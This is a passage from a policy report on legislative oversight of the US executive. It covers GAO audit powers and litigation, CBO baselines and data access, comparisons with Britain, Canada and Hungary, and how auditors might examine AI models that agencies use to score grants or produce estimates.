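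Republicans paused the deadline on Stansbury's resolution by adding a sentence to a procedural rule for debating five other measures. Under that sentence, no day from 29 April to 30 September 2025 counted as a legislative day for such resolutions. Members saw it just before the committee voted on the rule, according to the Dreier Roundtable. Democrats tried to remove it and lost 2–8 (House Rules Committee, *Vote No. 61*). The Washington Examiner's *House GOP shuts down Democrats’ oversight of Trump* named Stansbury's resolution among those affected. The House later blocked similar resolutions about DOGE's work at the Social Security Administration for the rest of the Congress, according to *Larson Blasts House Republican Vote Blocking Inquiries into ‘DOGE’ Data Theft*, from Rep. Larson's office.

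Stansbury's text only "requested" the documents, so the president could have ignored it even if the House had passed it. But a vote would have made Republicans say publicly whether they wanted the logs.

### Orders for papers in Britain and Canada

The British House of Commons can demand papers through a "humble address", a motion asking the monarch to have ministers produce them. By convention, it binds the government. In November 2018 members demanded the full legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but ministers published only a summary. On 4 December the Commons voted by 311 to 293 to find them in contempt, and they published the advice the next day, three weeks after the demand.

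Digital records proved harder to obtain. In September 2019 the Commons passed a motion demanding advisers' messages about suspending Parliament, including any on WhatsApp or private email. The government refused, and an election that December ended the dispute. The government had lacked a working majority in both disputes. A government with a secure majority can usually defeat such a motion.

Canada's House of Commons can also order documents, and the opposition has used the power most effectively against minority governments. In June 2021 the Commons summoned the head of the public health agency for a formal reprimand after the agency withheld papers about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory. The government asked a court to keep the papers secret, but dropped the case when an election was called. The parties later let a few members read everything while retired judges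 decided what to publish. This arrangement would also work for classified AI logs. In 2024 the Commons ordered papers about a green technology fund, and the government withheld parts of them. The resulting debate held up nearly all other business from late September until the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025.

### The new majorities of January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (NPR, 2026) reports that their committee staff said they intend to investigate Epstein and public corruption, among other subjects. NPR also expects scrutiny of Elon Musk, who led DOGE, so a committee may well seek DOGE's AI logs again. John Larson, the senior Democrat on the Social Security subcommittee, has promised to make subpoenas to DOGE his first order of business.

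House chairs will be able to issue subpoenas on their own. The Senate majority will be less free to sue, because Republicans had already won 43 seats in an early count, more than the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster (ABC News, *Democrats take the House. Here’s what they plan to investigate*, 2026). Gooding (2026), in *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin*, reports that a White House official reminded Democrats that the administration still controls the federal government.

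The *Playbook* advises committees to pick a few subjects, ask insiders which documents matter, and send letters before January so that new chairs can point to unanswered requests. One representative, by contrast, told Gooding's readers to expect subpoenas "like Mardi Gras beads". When Republicans took over the House in 2023, its Judiciary Committee asked the Justice Department and the FBI for testimony from more than 20 officials and for well over 100 sets of documents or information. A list that long lets the executive choose what to answer first. For the water grants, a focused demand might cover only the 900 scores, the instructions in force that week and the names of anyone who changed them.

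The article also recommends that Democrats collect examples of the administration's cooperation with Republican inquiries into the Biden years. The Justice Department let employees attend interviews without agency lawyers and shared information about charging decisions, though the executive has traditionally resisted both. The administration will say that these were voluntary favours, but they will make a flat refusal to cooperate harder to defend.

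Subpoenas and lawsuits rarely frighten an administration that expects them, so the article recommends withholding things the administration wants. A Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, which requires no one's signature. Congress can also "fence" money by blocking part of a budget until an agency hands something over. A recent defence law withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until he gave two committees unedited video of strikes on boats in the Caribbean. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* (2019) mentions a stronger version, in which a contempt vote would automatically cut off funds.

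Like a spending ban, a fence, which withholds money until an agency meets a condition, has to become law. Congress could use one to make an agency release its logs, but it would first have to make sure the agency was keeping them.

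## What can a legislature's audit office see?

GAO, Congress's audit office, doesn't need a subpoena or a vote to ask for an agency's records. Section 716 of title 31 of the US Code entitles it to whatever records it needs for its audits, and that covers the water agency's 900 scores as much as its receipts. Usually an auditor asks, an official sends the files, and nobody mentions the statute. If the agency refuses or stalls, GAO can escalate:

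1. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, sends the agency head a demand letter giving the legal authority for the request and the reason for it.
2. The agency head has 20 days to reply, and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why.
3. If GAO still can't see the record, the comptroller general may report the refusal to Congress, the president, the OMB director, the attorney general and the agency head.
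4. The president or the OMB director then has 20 days to block a lawsuit by issuing a certificate.
5. If neither does, the comptroller general may sue in the federal district court in Washington.

If GAO sent the water agency a demand letter on 1 March and reported the refusal on 21 March, it could sue in mid-April, which is quick compared with a House subpoena.

The certificate has to meet two conditions. The record must be one that the agency could withhold from the public as internal advice or as a law enforcement file, and disclosure must be reasonably likely to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". An agency that describes its model as advisory could probably meet the first condition. It would struggle to show that letting auditors see grant scores would do that much harm, especially because GAO must keep records as confidential as the agency does. But the statute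 has no procedure for challenging a weak certificate, and one of the two people who can sign it runs OMB, the office that GAO has most often accused of withholding money.

### Walker v. Cheney

GAO appears to have sued for records only once. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led an energy task force, and two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, asked GAO to find out who it had met with. Cheney's office refused to hand over the records. Comptroller General David Walker sent a demand letter in July and reported the refusal in August. He also dropped his request for minutes and notes, but still sought mainly the names of the people the task force had met, the dates and subjects of the meetings, and the costs. Nobody issued a certificate to block a lawsuit, and Walker sued in February 2002.

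Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He held that Walker lacked standing because Cheney's refusal had not harmed him personally. Any harm was to Congress, and Bates thought its general interest in information for future laws was too vague to support a lawsuit. He relied on a 1997 Supreme Court ruling that individual members of Congress could not sue over a loss of power that affected the whole institution. Neither chamber had voted to authorise Walker's suit, and no committee had subpoenaed the records.

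That last point seems to have mattered a great deal to Bates. In 2008 he let the House Judiciary Committee sue over the dismissal of US attorneys, after the committee had issued subpoenas and the full House had voted for the suit.

GAO announced in February 2003 that it would not appeal. It still thought Bates was wrong, but it expected an appeal to take several years and a lot of money, and the ruling had not rejected its right to the records. The choice was defensible, since a loss on appeal would have bound every district judge in Washington, but it left agency lawyers with a ruling to cite whenever GAO threatened to sue. In August 2003 GAO published what it could about the task force. Cheney's office had given it 77 pages that were supposed to show costs, and most contained no cost information.

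### The wage database and the intelligence agencies

GAO has had more success asking Congress to change the law. The Department of Health and Human Services runs the National Directory of New Hires, a database of wages and jobs that helps states find parents who owe child support. GAO wanted to use it to check whether people claiming benefits had unreported earnings. The department refused for years because the statute that created the directory didn't include GAO among its permitted users.

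In January 2017 Congress passed the GAO Access and Oversight Act, which provides that nothing in the Social Security Act limits GAO's access to records. Other departments hold tax, health and immigration data under other secrecy laws, so an agency that trained a model on such data could still argue that those laws limit GAO's access. The Act also directs courts to recognise GAO's authority to sue for records. Congress was plainly responding to Bates, who had noted that nobody authorised Walker's suit. A general authorisation may not be enough, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress can't waive. The D.C. Circuit's 2020 ruling that a House committee had standing to enforce a subpoena helps GAO, but a judge could still distinguish between a committee and an official who works for Congress.

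GAO has had the most trouble with the intelligence agencies. It gave up auditing the Central Intelligence Agency in the early 1960s because the agency wouldn't give it enough information. In 1988 the Justice Department advised that GAO had no right to review intelligence activities, on the theory that Congress had reserved them for its intelligence committees. Section 716 bars GAO from suing over anything the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

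Congress tried to settle the dispute in 2010 by ordering the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access. The rules, issued in 2011, tell agencies to cooperate by default but let them withhold information about sources, methods, covert action and other core intelligence work that the intelligence committees oversee. GAO objected that agencies could read those exceptions broadly. GAO can audit how an intelligence agency buys a computer system or clears its staff, but information about a model that picks surveillance targets would very likely fall within the exceptions.

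### When agencies don't answer

In 2025 some agencies ignored GAO. The Institute of Museum and Library Services missed a deadline of 5 May and didn't answer a reminder on 12 May. GAO used spending data instead, which showed that the institute had committed $89.9 million through eight grant programmes in the first five months of 2025, compared with $191 million in the same months of 2024. The institute's online calendar listed no public events after 10 December.

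The best evidence came from a lawsuit by 21 state attorneys general, in which the institute's acting director said in a sworn statement that it had terminated about 1,200 competitive grants and kept about 100. From his figures, GAO calculated that the cuts would leave about 19% of the money Congress had provided for everything except grants to states.

This was possible for two reasons that might not apply to an audit of an AI system. The law puts the burden on the executive to justify withholding funds, so GAO could count the institute's silence against it. If an agency ignores questions about a scoring model, nothing allows GAO to presume the model is unfair. The government also publishes its spending but hardly any of its models' outputs. Court records would help only if somebody had already sued and won access to the logs.

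GAO has also faced pressure over its own files. By April 2025 it was auditing how DOGE staff had handled data at several departments, including Labor, Education and the Treasury, according to WIRED. In May DOGE asked to assign a team to GAO. GAO refused, saying it belongs to the legislative branch and isn't subject to DOGE or to executive orders. GAO's files contain unpublished findings and the names of officials who talked to auditors, so a DOGE team with access to them might have been able to read GAO's audit of DOGE.

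To audit DOGE's access, GAO needs to know which accounts DOGE staff had, what each account could do, and what the staff did with them. In February 2025 a Treasury official told a federal court that the department had mistakenly given a DOGE employee the ability to change data in a payments system, when he should only have been able to read it. The department checked its logs and reported a preliminary finding that he had used the system only during a supervised demonstration and had done nothing unauthorised. Without the logs, the department would have had to rely on his account. GAO's job is to check findings like this one, which the department reached from its own logs.

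### How to audit a model

GAO published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. It groups an auditor's questions under governance (who is responsible for the system and what rules apply), data, performance and monitoring, and suggests what evidence to collect for each. In a 2024 report, GAO applied 11 of the framework's practices to a Department of Homeland Security tool that looks for personal information in reports about cyber threats. The department had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable.

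Auditors elsewhere have found similar gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, after the childcare benefits affair, and found that six fell short of its basic requirements. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in 2023 on a model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in benefit claims. The department admitted that it had limited ability to test whether the model treated some groups unfairly, partly because many claimants didn't answer optional questions about themselves. Even with full access, auditors would still have lacked the data they needed.

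For the water grants, an auditor would need four kinds of access:

| Access to | What the auditor could learn | What the auditor would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the 900 applications, and the origin of the training data | Whether the model used the facts that the statute makes relevant | Whether an error came from the application or the model |
| Logs: each score, with the model version, instructions, time and user | Whether the official ever departed from the ranking | Changes that somebody made halfway through the competition |
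| Tests: earlier results, and a working copy of the system | Whether the scores respond to things they shouldn't | Any fault that the agency and its supplier didn't look for |
| Staff: the official who approved the awards and the engineers who set up the model | Why they chose the criteria, and what they worried about | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

Auditors could also use the logs to settle whether the model was only advisory. If the official approved the top 140 towns in 12 minutes without changing the order, the model made the decision.

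To find out whether the model favoured professional writing, the auditor would have to run it. She could take 100 applications that towns wrote themselves, have a grant writer polish the prose without changing any facts about the pipes, and score both versions. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so she would also need to score some unchanged applications several times to measure that variation. Suppose the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average difference across 100 pairs would then have a standard error of about 0.7 points (5 × √2 ÷ √100). If polishing raised the average score by 4 points, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that difference, and any town that missed the cut-off by 2 points could reasonably complain.

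It is unclear whether GAO can insist on such a test. Its right to sue covers records, and an agency could argue that a new experiment isn't a record. The company might also have retired the model before the auditors arrived, and then nobody could repeat the scoring. Congress could deal with both problems by requiring agencies to keep a working copy of any model that ranks applicants and to let GAO use it.

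GAO has narrower access to the supplier. It can subpoena a company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see. Many large federal contracts have a clause letting GAO examine records directly related to the contract, which might not include the company's safety tests. Pentagon prototype agreements worth over $5 million normally have such a clause, though a senior official can waive it. A $1 licence may well have no such clause.

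### Why it matters who runs GAO

Section 716 gives the comptroller general the power to sign demand letters, report refusals and sue. If the comptroller general never used these powers, agencies could ignore GAO without anyone changing the law. Career staff would still do the audits, many of which Congress requires by statute, but would depend on agencies' goodwill.

Congress tried to protect the post by giving the comptroller general a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve, and by not letting the president dismiss the holder. Congress itself can remove a comptroller general by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty. Because Congress has that power, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the comptroller general could not order the spending cuts that a deficit law had assigned to him. A joint resolution is of limited use against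 a comptroller general who sides with the president, because the president can veto it.

The appointment is therefore the main safeguard. Under a 1980 law, a commission of 10 congressional leaders from both parties forms whenever the post falls vacant and must recommend at least three people to the president. The president makes the nomination, and the Senate votes on it. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes how past commissions worked. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight names, and President Reagan chose one of them, Charles Bowsher. In the 1990s the parties couldn't agree and sent President Clinton separate lists. He nominated David Walker, who was on both lists and on Clinton's own. The parties again sent separate lists in 2010, and President Obama chose Gene Dodaro, who was already the acting comptroller general.

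Britain gives the executive less control over who becomes the head auditor. The prime minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who is an opposition member, to propose a comptroller and auditor general, and the House of Commons then votes. The holder serves one 10-year term, and removal requires a vote of both Houses. A US president whose party controls the Senate can put an ally in the equivalent post without an opposition politician's agreement, but a British government can't, even with a large majority.

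### The nomination of Eric Ueland

Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown became acting comptroller general. The commission had still not met when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. On 11 November, Republican staff on the Senate Homeland Security Committee asked some Democratic offices for names by eight o'clock the next morning. The following Monday, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at OMB.

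Critics object to Ueland and to how he was chosen. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, called him a "Russ Vought acolyte", according to Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*. Lindgrensavage (2026), in *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought’s deputy to be budget watchdog*, argues that he has firmly supported the administration's attempts to take over the power of the purse. Her article appeared in the newsletter of Protect Democracy, which is suing OMB. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he will have to judge whether spending decisions by his former office broke the law. The administration also maintains that GAO has no authority over the executive branch, and a comptroller general who shared that view would be unlikely to send a demand letter. Walker, the comptroller general who sued Cheney, warned that skipping the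 commission would damage the credibility of whoever got the job.

Ueland's supporters reply that he knows Congress well. He was staff director of the Senate Budget Committee and chief of staff to a Senate majority leader. Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, said Democrats had known about the vacancy "for months and months and months" and could have sent in their own list, as each party did in 2010. That is a fair criticism of the delay, but it doesn't explain the overnight deadline. At his hearing on 19 November, Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and said he had barely discussed the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). Senator John Curtis, a Republican who had called Ueland a partisan pick, decided to vote for him after he promised to protect GAO's independence (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy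 Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*).

The best precedent for Ueland is Elmer Staats, who was deputy director of the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, when President Johnson chose him to run GAO in 1966. Ueland's supporters seem to have overlooked him, and Krawzak calls it unprecedented to put forward a top OMB official. In 1975 Staats brought the housing suit against the Ford administration, so a budget official can clearly become an independent auditor. But Staats had served presidents of both parties at the Bureau, and he had not spent the year before his appointment in an office that rejected GAO's rulings.

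The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. Gary Peters, its senior Democrat, called him "the most alarming" of the day's nominees, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (2026). Republican leaders wanted to confirm him in a single vote with many other nominees, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, refused to allow it. Tillis said the next day that he objected to the process, not to Ueland (Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026)), but in November he had said he couldn't imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from the people who put him there.

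As of 4 December the leaders had dropped Ueland from the group, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). They could still give him a separate vote, but that would use some of the few days left before Democrats take over the Senate in January. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat due to chair the committee, plans to look for a nominee both parties can support. Trump would still have to nominate that person, and until he does, GAO will have an acting head who has been reluctant to sue.

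## Who checks the executive's forecasts and cost estimates?

Auditors find out what a programme cost after an agency has spent the money, but legislators have to vote before then, so they need estimates. Until the 1970s, Congress relied heavily on the president's budget office for these. The 1974 Act that restricted impoundments also created the House and Senate budget committees and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gave Congress its own source of estimates.

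The president has no say in who runs CBO. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Congressional Budget Office* (2024), the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore appoint the director for a four-year term, and either chamber can remove the director by resolution. The current term ends on 3 January 2027, but Phillip Swagel, the economist who has run the office since 2019, may stay until a successor is appointed.

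### How CBO estimates what a bill will cost

CBO starts from its baseline, a ten-year projection of the budget and the economy that generally assumes current laws stay in place. It then estimates how much a bill would change spending and revenue relative to that projection. If a programme would cost $100 billion under the baseline and $90 billion under the bill, CBO scores the bill as saving $10 billion. This example comes from *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits.

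CBO also has to predict what people will do. The tax and spending law of July 2025, which Trump calls the One Big Beautiful Bill, ended health insurance tax credits for several groups of immigrants. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) describes how analysts costed the change. They took data on each group from the immigration service and the State Department, left out people who would not have qualified anyway, and estimated how many of the rest would have bought insurance. They assumed that recent immigrants claim federal benefits less often than similar people born in the United States. They concluded that 800,000 fewer immigrants a year would enrol through the insurance marketplaces, and that spending would fall by $69.8 billion over ten years. If 10% fewer would have enrolled without the law, the saving would be roughly $7 billion smaller.

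A manager reviews the estimate before CBO publishes it. For most tax provisions, CBO must use figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation, another congressional body. Hall (2018), then CBO's director, explained in *Testimony on Seven Things to Know About CBO's Analyses* that CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes but gives a specific dollar amount because the budget process requires one.

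The executive can change CBO's baseline without a vote in Congress. CBO counts the full effect of a final regulation and typically half the effect of a proposed one. If an agency proposes a rule that would save $20 billion, CBO lowers its baseline by $10 billion, and a bill to block the rule then appears to cost $10 billion.

### How a different baseline removes a cost

Suppose a temporary cut has reduced a tax's revenue from $400 billion a year to $360 billion, and the cut is about to expire. A bill would make it permanent and add a new cut worth $5 billion a year. The Treasury would then collect $3.55 trillion from the tax over ten years.

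- A current-law baseline assumes that the old cut expires, so it shows revenue of $4 trillion. The bill costs $450 billion.
- A current-policy baseline assumes that the old cut continues, so it shows revenue of $3.6 trillion. The bill costs $50 billion.

The government collects and borrows the same amount either way, but $400 billion has disappeared from the estimate.

Senate Republicans used this method in 2025 for the tax cuts from Trump's first term, most of which were about to expire. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjusted the baseline for enforcing Senate budget rules, and CBO prepared estimates against both the original and adjusted baselines, as CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) explains. CBO couldn't overrule him, because the 1974 Act lets the budget committees decide which estimates count for enforcement.

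Republicans had one good argument, that CBO's ordinary baseline doesn't strictly follow current law either. A 1985 law makes CBO assume that most large spending programmes will continue after they expire. In January 2025 that assumption added $1.8 trillion of spending over ten years, including $1.1 trillion for food assistance. CBO doesn't make the same assumption for expiring income tax cuts. But in 2017 Congress had kept down the official cost of these cuts by making them temporary. If the 2025 estimate also left out their cost after the original expiry date, no estimate used to enforce the rules would ever have counted it.

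### CBO against the White House

The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, produced much more favourable figures. The table compares the estimated effects on deficits over ten years. CBO's figures are for the final law and come from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*. The White House's figures come from the Council's *The One Big Beautiful Chart Book* (2025).

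| Estimate | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, without effects on growth | Adds $3.4 trillion | Saves $0.37 trillion |
| White House, with effects on growth | Saves $0.76 trillion | Saves $4.52 trillion |

The two offices agree that changing the baseline changes the estimate by about $3.8 trillion. Their estimates differ by another $4.2 trillion on either baseline. They may not have scored exactly the same version of the bill, but most of the $4.2 trillion gap seems to come from how they treat economic growth.

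The White House economists expected the bill to make the economy 4.6% to 4.9% larger over four years, according to The Fiscal Times' *White House Releases Wildly Optimistic Growth Projections for Megabill* (2025). They said growth from the tax provisions alone would cut deficits by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion (Washington Examiner's *White House predicts up to $2.3T in growth-induced deficit reduction*). A rough calculation shows how much revenue depends on the growth forecast. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year and the federal government collects about 17% of it, so an economy 4.6% larger would yield about $235 billion more a year, or $2.3 trillion over ten years. A 0.5% gain would yield about $26 billion a year.

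CBO estimated the economic effects of the version of the bill that the House passed in May. It found that growth would reduce deficits by $85 billion before interest, but that the extra borrowing would raise interest rates and cost the government more than that. Overall, the economic effects would add $432 billion to the bill's cost, according to CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*.

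The White House also publicised a forecast that federal debt would fall to 94% of GDP within a decade, while CBO expected 124%. Axios' *White House economists project falling deficits from Trump agenda* (2025) reported that the lower figure included the effects of tariffs and deregulation. Those effects may belong in a forecast of the whole economy, but a legislator who wants to know what a bill costs shouldn't count revenue from tariffs that aren't in it.

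So far the results favour CBO. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* shows GDP and revenue well below the White House's projections, and deficits and debt well above them. This is early evidence about a ten-year forecast, and it can't show how the economy would have done without the law. In April 2026 the White House still raised its estimate of the growth the law would bring (NTD, *White House Projects Economic Growth With One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, 2026).

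### CBO's right to agency data

To challenge the executive's figures, CBO needs the executive's data. The 1974 Act requires agencies to give the director "any available material" that the director considers necessary. Until 2024 it made an exception for material that another law barred agencies from disclosing, and agency lawyers could spend months arguing over what that covered. The House debate in the Congressional Record's *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024) includes several examples:

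- The Social Security Administration took more than a year to renew one data agreement.
- The federal disaster agency delayed flood insurance data because it was unsure that it could legally share them.
- The Census Bureau ran a "large and successful campaign" against giving CBO its data, according to Dan Crippen, a former CBO director.

Congress removed the exception in September 2024. CBO must protect the data as strictly as the agency does, and a later law can limit its access only by saying so explicitly. In *Statement on Signing the Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*, Biden (2024) interpreted the law as leaving agencies free to negotiate over privileged and sensitive information. CBO also has no equivalent of GAO's demand letters and right to sue. A year after the law was signed, CBO (2025) still listed agencies' responsiveness among its main difficulties.

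CBO can lose data without anybody refusing a request. The Education Department used to send it the incomes of students with federal grants and loans. In 2024 the department began getting some of that information directly from the tax authority, the IRS. That made it tax information, which a separate law protects and CBO has no authority to see for this purpose. Swagel (2026), in *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*, asked Congress to change that law, warning that the loss would significantly weaken CBO's analysis of student aid.

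Missing data also prevent CBO from checking its own past work. In 2022 it predicted that extra money for tax enforcement would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. Andrew Clyde, a Republican representative, pointed out that the government had reported only $1.3 billion. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only certain initiatives, that the IRS hadn't released the information needed to calculate the total, and that the IRS hadn't spent the money the way it told CBO in 2021 that it would. Without that information, Congress can't tell whether CBO's prediction was badly wrong.

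### Britain, Canada and Hungary

Many other countries have independent fiscal institutions, non-partisan public bodies that produce or check forecasts and cost estimates. Their legal powers are a poor guide to how well they can resist a government.

| Body | Mandate | Who appoints its head | Access to data | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Produces the official forecast and checks the government's costings | Finance minister, with a Commons committee's consent | Legal right to information it reasonably needs | Ministers announced large tax cuts in 2022 without its forecast |
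| Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer | Produces its own forecasts, and costings for members and parties | Government, with both chambers' approval (since 2017) | Legal right, except for cabinet secrets and some other material | Departments withheld details of spending cuts in 2012 |
| Hungary's Fiscal Council, 2009–10 | Produced forecasts and costings | Parliament, from an outside nomination | Legal right | Parliament took away its budget and staff |
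| Hungary's Fiscal Council, from 2011 | Gives opinions on the budget, and can block it while debt exceeds half of GDP | The country's president | Relies mainly on the central bank and audit office | Allies of the governing party held its seats |

In September 2022 the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, turned down the Office for Budget Responsibility's offer of a forecast to accompany £45 billion of tax cuts. Investors sold government bonds, and within weeks the government had reversed most of the plan and the prime minister had resigned. A 2024 law now requires the Office to assess any similarly large package. Also in 2024, the Office found that the Treasury had failed to tell it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets. The Office's right to information had not helped much because it didn't know what to ask for.

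Canada's first budget officer, Kevin Page, estimated in 2011 that new fighter jets would cost about $29 billion, nearly twice the government's figure. An outside review later put the cost at about $46 billion over a longer period. Page went to court in 2012 to get details of the government's spending cuts, but the judge dismissed the case.

Hungary's fiscal council criticised the new government's budget in 2010 and lost its staff at the end of that year. Its successor is the only one of these bodies that can block a budget. It is unlikely to use that power, because it has hardly any analysts and its members owe their posts to the governing party.

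There is some evidence that independent bodies improve forecasts. The economist Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that official forecasts in 33 countries overestimated the budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile, which takes key assumptions from panels of outside experts, had avoided this bias. In 2019 Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found that countries with fiscal councils tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Governments that want honest forecasts are more likely to create a council, so the councils may explain only part of the difference.

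### Using the executive's model

An office that has the executive's data can build its own model and reach a different answer. If it has only the executive's model, it can change the inputs it knows about but may never notice an assumption written into the code. With the incomes of a million borrowers, CBO could estimate how many would repay their loans under a new plan. If the Education Department gave it only a program that returned a total cost, CBO would have to rely on the department's assumptions about how borrowers behave.

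Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility shares its main economic model with the Treasury, and government departments draft the costings that it then questions. This reliance on the executive lets about 50 people cover the whole budget, and the Office can demand changes before it endorses a figure. But it is less likely than the US Congressional Budget Office to catch an error that it and the Treasury both make.

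CBO has a legal right to "information, data, estimates, and statistics". That list doesn't include models or code, although the law's phrase "any available material" might cover them. CBO may use an agency's facilities and staff only if the agency's head agrees, so it would probably need permission to run a model on the agency's computers.

### When an AI system produces the estimate

No major budget dispute seems to have depended on an AI system's estimate so far, so the likely effects can only be inferred. The most immediate is that the executive could test far more assumptions than CBO can. CBO can produce a simple estimate in a day, but complex ones can take several weeks, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports* (2020). An automated simulation might run thousands of versions of an estimate overnight.

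The executive could then publish the version it liked best. Suppose a policy saves nothing, but estimates of its savings vary with the assumptions, following a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of $10 billion. The highest estimate from 10 independent runs would average about $15 billion, and the highest from 1,000 runs about $32 billion. Each set of assumptions might look defensible on its own, so CBO would need a record of every run to see that the executive had picked an extreme one.

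Forecasts about AI offer a similar opportunity. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to economic growth. Doug Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would use a larger figure. If a president's economists assumed 0.5 points, they would project an economy about 4% larger than CBO's after ten years. That is nearly the size of the gain the White House claimed for the 2025 law. There is little history to test either assumption against.

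CBO would also need to be able to repeat the calculation, which for an ordinary simulation takes the code, the data and the settings. If the calculation used a language model, the agency would also have to keep a working copy of the model, for the same reasons as with the water agency's scoring model.

CBO publishes some of its code. By April 2026 it had 25 public repositories, including code for 10 models, one of which projects the budgetary effects of tariffs, according to CBO (2026). Researchers at Yale have used its code for taxes on capital to build their own model. But outsiders often can't replicate CBO's results, because the models use tax records and other confidential data. CBO withholds some models entirely, because users could work out the restricted inputs from its published projections. An agency could give the same reason for withholding an AI system trained on tax records.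 That reason would be much weaker for withholding it from CBO than from the public, because CBO already handles tax data under the IRS's security rules.

CBO uses AI mostly for routine work. It began experimenting with ChatGPT in 2023, and by January 2026 all its staff had access to two secure AI platforms, which they used to write code and documentation and to summarise draft bills. Two Republican representatives asked whether CBO had considered an AI system that would give members quick, informal cost estimates. CBO said it had not, and that the main obstacles would be skills and money.

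In autumn 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) learned that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its emails. It expected to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in 2026, about a tenth of its budget, and to shrink from 274 positions to about 268. For an office this small and short of money, the cheapest way to examine a large model used by the executive would probably be to run it with CBO's own assumptions. Congress could make that possible by adding models, code and records of past runs to the material agencies must hand over.

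## Can legislators trust the statistics the executive produces?

CBO and the White House disagreed about how fast the economy would grow after the 2025 tax law, but both started from official figures for output, jobs and prices. Agencies inside the executive produce those figures, and committees use them to judge whether policies work. The Census Bureau, for example, asks households whether they have hot and cold running water, so its survey could help show whether the water grants made any difference. Some spending also changes with the figures, without a vote. Inflation sets the annual rise in Social Security pensions, and *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) says that official statistics help determine how the government distributes hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

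### Why statisticians work for the executive

Statisticians need tax returns, benefit claims and other records that the executive holds, and the executive needs their results to run its programmes. Most countries therefore keep statistical agencies inside the executive and try to shield them from ministers. Britain goes further by making its Statistics Authority answer to Parliament instead of a minister. In the United States, most of the 16 recognised statistical agencies and units belong to departments whose performance their figures help measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the jobs and inflation figures, is part of the Labor Department.

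Some agency heads have fixed terms. The BLS commissioner serves four years, the Census director five and the education statistics commissioner six, according to *Leadership of the Federal Statistical Agencies* (2013), which the American Statistical Association keeps up to date. Career officials run most of the other agencies.

A 2018 law requires the agencies to be accurate and objective and to keep people's answers confidential. The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024) turned those duties into detailed rules:

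- Each agency publishes a calendar of regular releases before the year begins, and explains any change to it.
- The agency chooses its own methods, and the department can't require anyone outside the agency to approve the results.
- Other officials in the department can't comment on the figures before their release.
- The agency alone decides who may see confidential data, and it keeps a log of who did and when. Anyone who wilfully discloses the data faces up to five years in prison.

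Each department's inspector general must check compliance with the rule. The first reviews can't begin until 10 December 2026, two years after the rule took effect. The reports will go to congressional committees as well as to the department. However, OMB wrote the rule and could change it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to their figures to hide individual answers. The agencies may still merge categories or withhold numbers. The department had an argument, because noise makes figures for small places less accurate. But an existing rule leaves that choice to the statisticians, and Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines their authority.

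### The dismissal of August 2025

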